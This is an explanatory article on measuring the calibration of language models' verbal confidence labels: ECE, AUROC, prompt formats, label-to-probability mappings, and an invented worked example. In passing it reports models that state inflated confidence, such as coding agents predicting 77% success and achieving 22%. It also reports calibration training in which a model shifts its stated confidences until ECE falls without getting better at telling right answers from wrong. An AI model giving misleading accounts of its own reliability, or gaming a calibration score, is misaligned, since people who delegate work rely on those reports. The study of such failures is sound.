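# Expected calibration error for verbal confidence labels, and how it changes with task difficulty and success rate

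## What a confidence label claims and what calibration checks

A confidence label is a word, phrase or ordered category, such as "almost certain", "likely" or "unsure", that expresses a language model's confidence in an answer or in completing a task. To evaluate these labels, an evaluator collects many of them, checks every answer, and compares the confidence expressed with how often the model was right. Calibration is the agreement between the two. The most common measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between the probability a label stands for and the actual success rate. ECE can be small on tasks a model mostly gets right and large on tasks where it mostly fails, even when the model uses labels in much the same way on both. Part of that difference comes from the model and part from how evaluators measure calibration.

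### Why the labels should match results

People act on stated confidence. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) starts with a software engineer who, before handing a bug to a coding agent, wants to know how likely the agent is to fix it. She can delegate the bug if "almost certain" means success 19 times in 20, but if it means 2 times in 5, she should probably do the work herself, or at least review every line.

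The simplest formal version of her decision is a deferral rule. The rule in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) accepts the model's answer if its confidence reaches a single threshold and otherwise sends the question to a human. Coverage is the share of questions the model answers alone, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Raising the threshold always lowers coverage, but it lowers risk only if answers with higher confidence are more often correct.

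An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, so an early mistake can affect every later step. For this reason, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) treats estimating reliability during the run as the goal. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, wants a confidence at each step so that the agent can decide whether to continue, verify its situation or hand over to a human. That confidence refers to the eventual success of the whole attempt, since several different actions may be acceptable at any one step. Every confidence label needs to refer to a specific event in this way. "Likely" makes a different claim about the next command than about the finished task, so an evaluator has to score each claim against its own outcome.

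### Calibration, the reliability diagram and the signed gap

Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, gives a plain case. Ten answers carry a confidence of 0.7. If seven of them are right, the model is calibrated at that level; if only four are right, it is not. Full calibration requires the same match at every level the model uses. Writing C for stated confidence and Z for the outcome (1 for a success, 0 for a failure), the condition is

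Pr(Z = 1 | C = p) = p, for every p.

Calibration is a condition on groups of cases, so no single outcome can refute it. In *Calibration of Probabilities*, a review of how well people judge probabilities, Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976) explain that a statement rated 0.7 may turn out false without discrediting the rating, but if someone rates 10,000 independent statements at 0.7 and only 25 are true, something is wrong. The groups also have to be fairly large. In the review's preliminary simulations, a judge who said 0.2 where 0.35 was correct, and 0.8 where 0.7 was correct, could look perfectly calibrated on a 100-item test up to half the time.

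Calibration is defined for numerical probabilities, so someone must decide which probability a label such as "almost certain" stands for before checking its calibration. The rule that assigns probabilities to labels is called a mapping, and the probability it assigns is the label's stated confidence. When a model gives a number directly, that number is the stated confidence.

A reliability diagram plots stated confidence on the horizontal axis and success rate on the vertical axis, with one point for each confidence level. If the model is perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal show overconfidence, where the model succeeded less often than it claimed, and points above it show underconfidence. Many authors scale each point by the number of answers it represents, which is sensible because a point based on three answers means little even if it is far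 from the diagonal.

Evaluators who want a single number that shows direction use the signed gap, which is the mean stated confidence minus the success rate. It is positive for overconfidence and negative for underconfidence. Some of the agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested predicted they would succeed 77% of the time and succeeded 22% of the time, a signed gap of +0.55. Human judges rarely show a gap this large. In a 1962 experiment that Lichtenstein and colleagues describe, psychology undergraduates sorted 200 personality-test profiles into psychiatric and medical patients with a mean confidence of 0.78 and an accuracy of 70%, a gap of +0.08. On the easy profiles alone, the undergraduates and two groups of clinicians had a mean confidence of 0.83 and an accuracy of 87%, a gap of −0.04.

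A model can be miscalibrated even when its signed gap is near zero, because errors in opposite directions cancel. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) contains an example. Over 554 placement decisions by GPT-4.1, the mean elicited belief was 0.547 and the share of correct placements was 0.534, a signed gap of only +0.013. The ECE was 0.152, so the model must have been overconfident at some confidence levels and underconfident at others by similar amounts.

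### From weather forecasters to language models

Checking worded confidence against results is an old practice. In 1906 W. Ernest Cooke, the government astronomer for Western Australia, published results for 1,951 weather predictions that he had weighted by confidence. Lichtenstein and colleagues report that predictions with weight 5 ("almost certain to be verified") came true 98.5% of the time, those with weight 4 ("normal probability") 93.8%, and those with weight 3 ("doubtful") 78.7%. Cooke's papers were long considered the first explicit treatment of uncertainty in weather forecasting, but Murphy (1998), in *The early history of probability forecasts*, reported that some of the reasoning had appeared earlier.

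Nearly four in five of Cooke's "doubtful" forecasts came true, but we can't tell whether he was underconfident because he never said what probability "doubtful" stood for. Psychologists had the same problem in the 1950s. In one listening experiment, people rated their confidence on a six-step verbal scale, from positive that they had received the message correctly to positive that they had received it incorrectly. Lichtenstein and colleagues note that such a scale can reveal shifts between conditions but cannot show whether any one listener is calibrated. Other experimenters avoided the problem by defining confidence in their instructions. In 1957, Joe Adams told his subjects to pick a number from 0 to 100 so that about p percent of the responses they gave at confidence p would be correct. A 1976 review of this research found that experienced weather forecasters did well, while nearly everyone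 else tended to overestimate how much they knew.

*Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) brought language models into this literature. Earlier work had mostly estimated a model's confidence from the probabilities it assigns to tokens, the word fragments it produces. Those probabilities apply to particular phrasings, so when a true claim can be phrased in many ways, each phrasing may get a low probability. Lin and colleagues wanted the model to state its confidence in the claim itself in ordinary language, which they called verbalized probability. They trained GPT-3 further on arithmetic questions, and the target for each question was the model's own success rate on problems of that type. The target was either a number or one of five words, each covering an interval 0.2 wide, and they scored a word using the midpoint of its interval. As far as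 they knew, nobody had previously shown a model expressing calibrated uncertainty about its own answers in natural language.

A year later, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) did without the extra training in *Just Ask for Calibration*. They asked chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude to choose from a list of expressions that ran from "Almost certain" to "Almost no chance". This approach was appealing partly because anyone who can prompt a model can ask it for a label, while companies often do not release their models' token probabilities.

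### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose a model answers 615 of 1,000 questions correctly and states a confidence of 0.615 every time. Its confidence matches its accuracy, so it is perfectly calibrated, with a signed gap and an ECE of zero. But its stated confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check, because it is the same for right and wrong answers. In 1976, Lichtenstein and colleagues worried that trainees could game calibration feedback by always giving the overall rate, which would yield "excellent calibration but no information".

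The constant forecaster lacks discrimination, the ability of a confidence signal to separate successes from failures. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes it as the probability that a randomly drawn correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn incorrect one, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every success outranks every failure. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so it requires an agreed ranking of the labels but no mapping from words to probabilities.

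A confidence signal can rank successes above failures without being well calibrated, and the reverse is also possible. The GPT-4.1 placements in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* had a second confidence signal, taken from the model's token probabilities. It ranked successes above failures about as well as the elicited belief did, with an AUROC of 0.644 against 0.648. But the token probabilities averaged 0.973, for a signed gap of +0.438. Anyone who took them at face value would have expected almost no errors, when nearly half the placements were wrong.

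A constant forecaster, which gives every question the same probability, is hard to beat on calibration as long as the success rate stays the same. Lin and colleagues included one as a baseline, with its probability chosen on the training questions. On one of their two evaluation sets, where the model's success rate had changed little from training, the constant forecaster had a calibration error of 8.5 percentage points, compared with 19.0 for the trained model's verbalized numbers. On the other set, where the success rate had risen sharply, the constant forecaster's error was 31.1 points and the trained model's was 16.4.

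Real labels can drift towards the same behaviour. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, had small Qwen2.5 models choose among five labels, from "certain" to "no idea", and compared the labels with a costlier signal, the agreement among ten sampled answers to the same question. On 842 questions, of which the models got 28% right, the labels had the lower ECE, 0.037 against 0.070. The comparison reversed on resolution, a measure of how far the success rates at different confidence levels spread around the overall rate:

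resolution = (1/N) Σ nₖ (aₖ − ā)²

Here nₖ is the number of answers at level k, aₖ their success rate, ā the overall success rate and N the total number of answers. A constant forecaster has one level, with a success rate equal to ā, so its resolution is zero. The labels had a resolution of 0.032 and the sampled answers 0.064. Ghosh and colleagues attribute the labels' good ECE to clustering near the overall success rate. After recalibration, the labels' stated confidence never rose above 0.50 in nine of the ten combinations of model and question set. All the models came from one family and none was large, so the exact ratio between the two resolutions may not hold for larger models or other families.

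Training against calibration error can push a model the same way. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, tracked Qwen3-8B through reinforcement learning that penalized the squared difference between confidence and outcome. ECE fell, but AUROC did not rise. The model had shifted its answers among a few confidence values it used often until its average confidence roughly matched its accuracy, without getting better at distinguishing its correct answers from its wrong ones.

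*How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports AUROC instead of calibration, on the grounds that models often express verbal confidence on a distorted scale but may still order their answers correctly. An ordering is enough for someone who plans to send the least confident tenth of answers to a reviewer. It does not help the engineer with the bug, who has only one task and wants to know whether "almost certain" is good enough.

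### A worked example

All the calculations below use the same invented data. A model attempts 1,000 tasks, 500 easy and 500 hard, and attaches one of three confidence labels to each. The evaluator classified the tasks as easy or hard before the model attempted them.

| Label | Easy: times used | Easy: successes | Easy: success rate | Hard: times used | Hard: successes | Hard: success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
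| Almost certain | 400 | 380 | 0.95 | 250 | 100 | 0.40 |
| Likely | 80 | 60 | 0.75 | 150 | 45 | 0.30 |
| Unsure | 20 | 10 | 0.50 | 100 | 20 | 0.20 |
| All | 500 | 450 | 0.90 | 500 | 165 | 0.33 |

The model uses lower confidence labels on harder tasks. It uses "almost certain" on 80% of the easy tasks and 50% of the hard ones, and it uses "unsure" five times as often on the hard ones. This adjustment is much too small, since the success rate drops from 0.90 to 0.33.

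In both halves, tasks labeled "almost certain" succeed most often and those labeled "unsure" least often. The labels separate successes from failures better on the easy tasks (AUROC 0.73) than on the hard ones (0.59), and the AUROC over all 1,000 tasks is 0.68. With only three labels, about four in ten success-failure pairs are ties, which lowers all three values.

A deferral rule could let "almost certain" answers through and send everything else to a human. Over the whole set, the model would then handle 650 tasks alone and fail on 170 of them, a risk of 26%. The risk is 5% on the easy tasks and 60% on the hard ones, where the model fails on 150 of the 250 tasks it handles alone.

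## Asking a model for a confidence label

The labels in the worked example came from a prompt. The evaluator chooses what form the confidence takes, how many levels to offer, when to ask, and how much of its own work the model can see when it replies, and these choices all affect the ECE.

### Words, categories or numbers

The least restrictive prompts let the model choose how to word its confidence. One prompt in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) asks for a one-sentence answer and tells the model to hedge precisely if it is uncertain. The replies read like ordinary writing, but the model may use "I am not very sure" for one question and "we believe" for the next. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that such phrases are not directly comparable, so researchers have to convert them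 to scores using human ratings, a small set of checked answers or a second model as judge. The same review warns that any stated confidence, in words or numbers, may reflect a learned style of communication more than the model's knowledge.

A fixed list of ordered labels makes the replies comparable. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) lists ten, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each with a probability range. "Likely", for example, means 0.6 to 0.7. The model returns only the label's name. Printing the ranges defines each label before the model chooses, much as Joe Adams did for his subjects in 1957. Without the ranges, the labels are closer to everyday speech, but the prompt doesn't specify which probabilities they represent.

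A number needs no mapping and allows finer distinctions than a word, but it still depends on the prompt's wording. For example, a prompt in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) defines 100 as total certainty and 70 as "moderately confident", which is itself a small mapping between words and numbers.

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared a label alone, a label with a printed range, and a bare probability. It focused mainly on reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. On two sets of factual questions, three of these models got 69–83% of TriviaQA and 45–58% of NonambigQA right.

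| Model and question set | ECE: label only | ECE: label with range | ECE: number | AUROC: label only | AUROC: label with range | AUROC: number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen, TriviaQA | 0.059 | 0.042 | 0.184 | 0.762 | 0.782 | 0.806 |
| GLM-Z1, TriviaQA | 0.080 | 0.029 | 0.080 | 0.777 | 0.777 | 0.832 |
| EXAONE-Deep, TriviaQA | 0.108 | 0.104 | 0.133 | 0.805 | 0.763 | 0.841 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen, NonambigQA | 0.219 | 0.195 | 0.380 | 0.736 | 0.749 | 0.770 |
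| GLM-Z1, NonambigQA | 0.143 | 0.209 | 0.306 | 0.719 | 0.721 | 0.784 |
| EXAONE-Deep, NonambigQA | 0.302 | 0.288 | 0.330 | 0.768 | 0.743 | 0.796 |

Bare numbers had the highest ECE in every row (tied once) and also the highest AUROC. They are better than labels for ranking answers, but worse for anyone who takes the stated confidence at face value. Printing a range with each label gave the lowest ECE in five of the six rows, but it doesn't help every model. On both question sets, the four models that Yoon and colleagues tested without extended reasoning had a lower ECE with the label alone than with the label and a range.

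Another experiment found a much wider gap between words and numbers. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026) gave the small model Qwen3-4B 450 short logic stories. In 300 of them, the evidence left the answer open. For example, a pencil is in one of three boxes, and the story rules out only one. When the model completed a sentence in words, it wrongly expressed certainty ("is" where "might be" was right) in 14% of the open stories. When it could reply "I don't know", it wrongly gave a definite answer in 27%. When it answered on a scale from 1 to 5, it wrongly gave a 5 in 80%.

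The scoring was lenient for numeric ratings, since even a 4 counted as uncertain. But the model rated its confidence without first writing an answer, so a 5 could in principle mean it was certain that the story leaves the matter open. The result also comes from one model with its reasoning mode switched off.

### How many levels the model actually uses

A model asked for its confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 may use only a few of the 101 possible values. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) found that Qwen3-32B gave eight distinct confidence values on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences to classify as positive or negative. More than half of its replies were exactly 95%. The paper found the same pattern across four datasets and two models. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*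 (2026) reports that models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, when simply asked for a percentage, give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not the answer is right.

In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) tested whether the scale itself contributes to this. Six models answered questions on general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions, and rated their confidence as an integer after each answer. Only the range of the scale changed. Its lower end always meant "no confidence at all" and its upper end "absolute certainty". On the usual 0–100 scale, each model used between 15 and 28 different integers, and the three it used most made up 78.2% to 92.1% of its replies.

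Dai and Wang rescaled all replies to run from 0 to 1 and compared the scales on ECE and metacognitive efficiency. Metacognitive efficiency is a ratio from signal detection theory that measures how well confidence separates right from wrong answers, relative to how well the model does the task. A value of 1 means no available information is lost.

| Model | Efficiency: 0–20 | Efficiency: 0–50 | Efficiency: 0–100 | ECE: 0–20 | ECE: 0–50 | ECE: 0–100 |
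|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| LLaMA-4-Scout | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

The 0–20 scale did best for every model on both measures. A 0–5 scale did worse than 0–100 on both. Dai and Wang attribute the pattern largely to models learning to prefer round numbers in training. When they switched to a 0–73 scale, 71% to 83% of replies were still multiples of five. When they raised the lower end to 60, replies still clustered near the top, and GPT-5.2's efficiency fell from 0.92 to 0.69. On a scale from 3 to 38, up to 21% of a model's replies fell outside the range.

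The advantage of the 0–20 scale needs independent replication before anyone relies on it. The efficiency measure splits replies into high and low at a cut-off of 0.9 or 0.95, which affects each scale differently. Only a 5 exceeds 0.9 on the 0–5 scale, while both 19 and 20 do on the 0–20 scale. Some of the published figures are also inconsistent. Gemini 3.1 Pro reportedly gave 100 on 68.4% of questions and was right on 79% of those, against 78% overall. With those figures its AUROC could not be much above 0.6, but the paper lists 0.79. The clustering is better supported, because other studies found it too.

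Dai and Wang tested only numeric scales, so their preference for 21 levels doesn't apply to a list of words. But with words too, the levels a model uses matter more than the levels it is offered. In the worked example, 650 of the 1,000 labels are "almost certain", 230 are "likely" and 120 are "unsure". Merging "likely" and "unsure" into one label would lower the overall AUROC only from 0.68 to 0.67.

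### Whether different formats agree

If a model had one underlying confidence in each answer, different formats should at least rank its answers in a similar order. Ghosh and colleagues tested this in their audit of five Qwen2.5 models. They asked about the same questions in three formats: an integer from 0 to 100, a choice among five labels, and a choice to answer or pass, with 1 point for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass. Before running the test, they set a rank correlation of 0.60 between every pair of formats as the standard for a stable signal. (A correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation.)

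All three correlations were weak, at 0.126 between numbers and labels, 0.247 between labels and the pass decision, and −0.069 between numbers and the pass decision.

Clustering explains some of this disagreement. Of 15,000 numerical replies, 13,121 were 90 or higher, which leaves little order to compare. Clustered numbers can't explain why labels and pass decisions agreed so poorly, although a decision with only two outcomes limits how high that correlation can go. For a model with probability p of being right, answering earns p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2 points on average, so passing makes sense only if p is below 2/3. Models contradicted their own numbers by passing on 26.8% of the questions where they had stated 90 or more. The one model without instruction tuning used almost only two of the five labels, "certain" and "no idea".

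Other work suggests milder effects. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) tried seven versions of the confidence request, with different number ranges, different key words ("probability", "certainty", "confidence") and worded expressions. The robustness score was 0.913 when the request varied and 0.986 in a comparison where it stayed the same. The two studies measure stability differently, so neither result refutes the other. Still, an evaluator shouldn't assume that a result obtained with labels will hold for numbers from the same model.

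### Before, with or after the answer

Asking before the attempt and asking afterwards are requests for two different probabilities. *CALIBER* (2026) writes them as

p_question = Pr(correct | x) and p_answer = Pr(correct | x, z, ŷ),

where x is the question, z the model's reasoning and ŷ its answer. The first is the chance that the model will solve the question at all, and the second is the chance that this particular answer is right. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) has a prompt for each. One tells the model not to solve the problem and to estimate its chance of solving it, and the other shows the finished answer and tells the model not to solve the problem again. The engineer who is deciding whether to delegate a bug needs the first probability. Once she has a patch and is deciding whether to merge it, she needs the second.

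*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared confidence judgements made before and after answering, on question sets with 1,800 samples per subject area. The later judgements were better calibrated and more predictive in nearly all settings. The gains were mostly modest, with the largest in mathematics.

With coding agents, however, Kaddour and colleagues found that estimates made before the run tended to separate successes from failures better than those from a standard review afterwards, although the agent had less information before the run and the differences were not always significant. Agents were best calibrated when the review prompt told them to look for bugs. One plausible explanation is that seeing finished work makes an agent more confident unless it is prompted to look for faults.

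An evaluator can ask a model to state its confidence in the same reply as its answer or in a second turn. Using a single reply takes only one model call and keeps the reasoning in context, but the request for confidence may change the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) prompted the same models once for a short answer and once for an answer with a probability. The answers differed on 59.5% of questions. This figure overstates the effect of asking for confidence, because any difference in spelling counted as a different answer and the two prompts differed in other ways.

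Asking for confidence in a second turn leaves the answer fixed, so the evaluator can collect labels in several formats for the same answer, but it can also make the labels less reliable. When Yoon and colleagues moved the confidence judgement to a second turn, AUROC fell for three of the four models without extended reasoning, on both question sets. For GLM-4 on TriviaQA, AUROC fell from 0.675 to 0.631 and ECE rose from 0.084 to 0.150.

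*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models were more confident in an answer when it was presented as their own earlier reply than when it was part of the user's message. A second-turn prompt that refers to "your previous answer" may therefore get higher confidence labels than one that refers to "the answer".

### Whether the model sees its own reasoning

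If a second request asks for the confidence label, it can include the model's reasoning or leave it out. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* uses a ten-category prompt that contains only the question, the answer options and the earlier answer, with an instruction not to reason further. This keeps the conditions uniform but may omit useful evidence.

Yoon and colleagues measured how much reasoning affects confidence labels by editing the reasoning of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, then asking for its answer and confidence again. On TriviaQA, the full reasoning gave an ECE of 0.042 and an AUROC of 0.782. Without any reasoning, ECE was 0.150 and AUROC was 0.689, although accuracy dropped only from 0.727 to 0.697. When they kept only the steps that supported the final answer and cut the alternatives the model had considered and rejected, accuracy held at 0.731, but ECE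 rose to 0.161 and AUROC fell to 0.734. The rejected alternatives evidently helped the model judge its answer, so a summary that omits them is a poor substitute for the full reasoning.

Removing phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" worsened ECE to 0.109 but improved AUROC to 0.837, because the model then used almost no labels except 95% and 65%, and its answers at 95% were generally right. Removing the passage in which the model explicitly assessed its confidence made little difference.

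### What to fix and record

An evaluator should use the same protocol for every task and publish enough detail for someone else to repeat it. Kim and Kang show how much an unreported detail can matter. For five models and four question sets, they held each answer, its stated confidence and its grade fixed, and changed only the text that preceded the answer when they measured its token probability. Average AUROC for the token probabilities was 0.568 when that text was a bare question and 0.757 when it was the prompt that had produced the answer. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, switching the text changed whether stated confidence or token probability had the lower ECE.

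Stated confidence also changed when Kim and Kang supplied the answer to be rated. On TriviaQA, the standard form of a correct answer received 0.114 more confidence than another accepted form. Across the question sets, a correct answer received only 0.056 more than a plausible wrong one.

The record should contain the sampling settings, the exact answer the model rated, and the full prompt, including any system text. It should also list the labels in order, with any printed ranges, and state when the model was asked for a label and whether the reasoning was visible.

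The grading rule also affects the signed gap, which is average confidence minus accuracy. When Kim and Kang required an exact match with a reference answer, average accuracy on three of their question sets fell from 0.493 to 0.387. The stricter rule therefore raised the gap by 0.106, although the model's replies were the same.

A study needs a rule for handling unreadable replies. In pilot runs by Dai and Wang, about 8% of replies contained decimals or ranges such as "85–90" until the prompt required an integer. Dropping such replies can bias the sample. Kim and Kang lost the most replies, about a tenth, in a combination where long answers often hit the length limit before the model gave its probability. Counting the dropped replies separately for easy and hard tasks would show whether most of them come from one group.

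The evaluator should store each label exactly as the model gave it, because a file that contains only the converted number, such as 0.95, can't be rescored under a different mapping.

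## Turning confidence labels into probabilities

An evaluator can take a label's probability from an agreed scale, from a survey of readers, or from the model's record of right and wrong answers. The best source depends on which of two questions the evaluator wants to answer.

To measure how much a confidence label would mislead a listener, the evaluator needs the listener's meaning, which is the probability people take the label to express. In the worked example, the model succeeded on 73.8% of the tasks it labeled "almost certain", while most people take the phrase to mean 90% or more.

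The labels carry usable information. The success rate was 73.8% for "almost certain", 45.7% for "likely" and 25% for "unsure". Someone who knew these rates could use the labels to decide which results to check. The labels would be just as useful if the model had written A, B and C instead, because their empirical meaning is the success rate associated with each one.

### Conventions

The simplest procedure is to fix the values before looking at any results. If the prompt printed a range with each label, the usual value is the midpoint, so a "likely" defined as 0.6 to 0.7 becomes 0.65. If the labels have only an order, the evaluator can cut the scale from 0 to 1 into k equal ranges and again take midpoints, which gives the i-th label from the bottom a value of

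(2i − 1) / 2k.

For three labels, the midpoints are 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6, the thirds mapping used in the worked example. Evenly spaced values can also run from 0 to 1. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* uses 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 for five levels of confidence, so the top level means certainty. Midpoints would give 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9.

Evaluators can also choose values that seem to fit ordinary usage. The convention mapping in the worked example does this by assigning 0.95 to "almost certain", 0.75 to "likely" and 0.50 to "unsure".

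Using a conventional scale assumes that the speaker and the listener both follow its definitions. This is fair to the model if the prompt included the definitions, but people often ignore such scales. In 1964 Sherman Kent proposed one for the CIA, with "almost certain" at 93% and "probable" at 75%. *Perception of Probability Words* (Fagen-Ulmschneider, 2019) describes a later study in which 23 NATO officers put numbers on phrases in sentences such as "It is highly likely that the Soviets will invade Czechoslovakia". The officers knew Kent's scale but didn't follow it. Kent also listed "unlikely" under "chances about even", with a range of 40% to 60%, while respondents to a 2019 survey gave it a median of 20%.

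Even spacing also ignores what the words mean. The thirds mapping assigns "unsure" a probability of 1/6, so an answer labeled "unsure" is scored as if the model had given it a five-in-six chance of being wrong.

### Surveys of what people take the words to mean

In a survey mapping, researchers ask a sample of readers what probability each phrase conveys, then use the mean or median instead of the evaluator's own judgement. This assumes that the respondents resemble the people who will read the model's labels.

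Many papers on language models use the survey in *Perception of Probability Words*. It had 123 respondents, mostly undergraduates, who rated 17 phrases. Some of the results were:

| Phrase | Median | Middle half of responses |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95% | 90–98% |
| Highly likely | 90% | 80–95% |
| We believe | 75% | 65–85% |
| Likely | 70% | 65–75% |
| Probably | 70% | 60–75% |
| About even | 50% | 50–50% |
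| Unlikely | 20% | 10–30% |
| Almost no chance | 2% | 1–5% |

Up to half of the responses fall outside these ranges. The numbers are rounded, since 85.8% of the responses ended in 0 or 5.

In *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions*, Mosteller and Youtz (1990) compiled the average probabilities that people assigned to 52 expressions in 20 studies. The respondents were mainly students, physicians, other medical workers and science writers. For most expressions, the averages varied only modestly between groups, despite differences in the instructions and context. "Possible" was an exception because it had distinctly different meanings for different people.

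Mosteller and Youtz also found a rough rule for modifiers: "very" halves the distance to the nearer end of the scale. If "likely" means 70%, "very likely" should mean about 85%. The human ratings compiled in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) fit the rule well. They put "likely" at 0.655, so the rule predicts 0.83 for "very likely", and the listed value is 0.853. For "very unlikely", the rule predicts 0.10 and the listed value is 0.116.

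Individual readers differ much more than the averages do. In a survey of 142 radiologists described in *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (Wang, Lam and colleagues, 2024), 4.9% put "possibly" at 0–5%, 17.6% at 10–25%, and 16.9% at 25–75%. For *CAPphrase*, Kucharski (2026) collected ratings of 19 phrases from more than 5,000 people through an online quiz. His article *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* reports that "realistic possibility" had the highest variance, although British intelligence officially defines it as 40–50%. People also split almost evenly on whether "could happen" or "might happen" was more probable.

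Context can also affect how people read a phrase, because they may confuse the speaker's beliefs with their own. To limit this, *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (Belem, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) used statements about strangers that respondents couldn't check, so they had little besides the phrase to base their answers on. The study showed 94 people sentences such as one person's belief that it is "likely" that her boss has two pets, and asked how probable the speaker thought it was. Each person rated 14 phrases twice, in steps of five percentage points. The most common answer rose steadily from the weakest phrase to the strongest, in line with earlier studies.

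Finding a value for a less common phrase requires combining surveys, which again involves choosing conventions. The table by Duan and colleagues covers 115 phrases, with an average of 336 ratings each. It takes some values from published means, some from the midpoint of the middle half of responses, and some from ratings on a seven-point scale, rescaled linearly to 0 to 1. Some of the resulting values are oddly ordered, with "absolutely certain" (0.920) below "certain" (0.962) and "quite probable" below "probable".

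For the labels in the worked example, this table gives 0.920 for "almost certain" and 0.655 for "likely". It doesn't list "unsure", but it gives 0.420 for "not sure". All three values are a little below those in the convention mapping and much closer to them than to those in the thirds mapping, so the convention mapping is a reasonable approximation of the probabilities a listener would infer from the labels.

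### How models read the same words

Belem and colleagues also gave their task to ten language models, and seven assigned probabilities much as people did. But the models' own knowledge influenced their answers far more than people's knowledge influenced theirs. When a statement could be checked, the models' estimates of the speaker's confidence depended on whether the statement was true.

When evaluators use a second model to turn hedges into numbers, and that model can answer the question itself, it may assign a higher probability to "It is probably Lima" when Lima is correct than to a wrong answer with the same hedge. This would make the first model's hedging appear more informative than it is. Replacing the answer with a placeholder before scoring should remove most of the problem.

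Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, tested the words on their own. They asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, what probability each of 11 expressions conveys, ten times per expression, and compared the results with the human averages from Mosteller and Youtz. The models' averages put the expressions in the same order as the human averages, and matched them closely for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". For the other expressions, the models tended to give higher probabilities than people did. The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51% for the models and 37% for people.

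The same study asked models to choose a phrase for a number and then, in a separate request, to choose a number for that phrase. Most models chose roughly the original number, but a few did no better than chance. Evaluators who want to know how people interpret a phrase should therefore be careful about using a model's interpretation instead, especially a small model's.

A model may interpret "likely" as 70% in someone else's sentence and still be right only 45.7% of the time when it attaches "likely" to its own work. Detecting this gap requires comparing the model's labels with outcomes.

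### Fitting each label to its success rate

To find the empirical meaning, the evaluator takes a set of questions with known answers, counts how often the model was right under each label, and uses that rate as the label's value. In the worked example, the fitted mapping does this over all 1,000 tasks:

| Label | Convention mapping | Thirds mapping | Fitted mapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 0.95 | 0.833 | 480/650 = 0.738 |
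| Likely | 0.75 | 0.500 | 105/230 = 0.457 |
| Unsure | 0.50 | 0.167 | 30/120 = 0.250 |

Counting is enough when every answer has exactly one label from a short list. Free text is harder, since one answer may contain several hedges and many hedges are rare. Duan and colleagues developed a method called VOCAL for this case. They prompt the model to include uncertainty phrases in its answer and to list them separately. The confidence of an answer is the average of the values c of its phrases, and VOCAL chooses those values to minimize the cross-entropy loss,

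−z log c − (1 − z) log(1 − c),

averaged over the training answers, where z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This loss is large when a phrase with a high value accompanies a wrong answer or a phrase with a low value accompanies a right one. For a phrase that appears alone in n answers, k of them correct, the loss is smallest at c = k/n. With one label per answer, VOCAL's main objective therefore gives the same values as counting.

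A second term handles rare phrases by penalizing differences between the values of similar phrases. Duan and colleagues measure similarity by "3-gram" overlap, which appears to mean shared three-character sequences. This is a questionable measure of meaning, because "likely" and "unlikely" share four of their six distinct sequences, so the penalty pulls their values together, while "likely" and "probable" share none. The penalty's small default weight limits the damage for common phrases, but not for the rare phrases it is meant to help.

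The fitted values for GPT-4o on SciQ, a set of science exam questions, differed greatly from human readings:

| Phrase | Human value | Value fitted to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Absolutely certain | 0.920 | 1.000 |
| Sure | 0.830 | 0.839 |
| I think | 0.630 | 0.710 |
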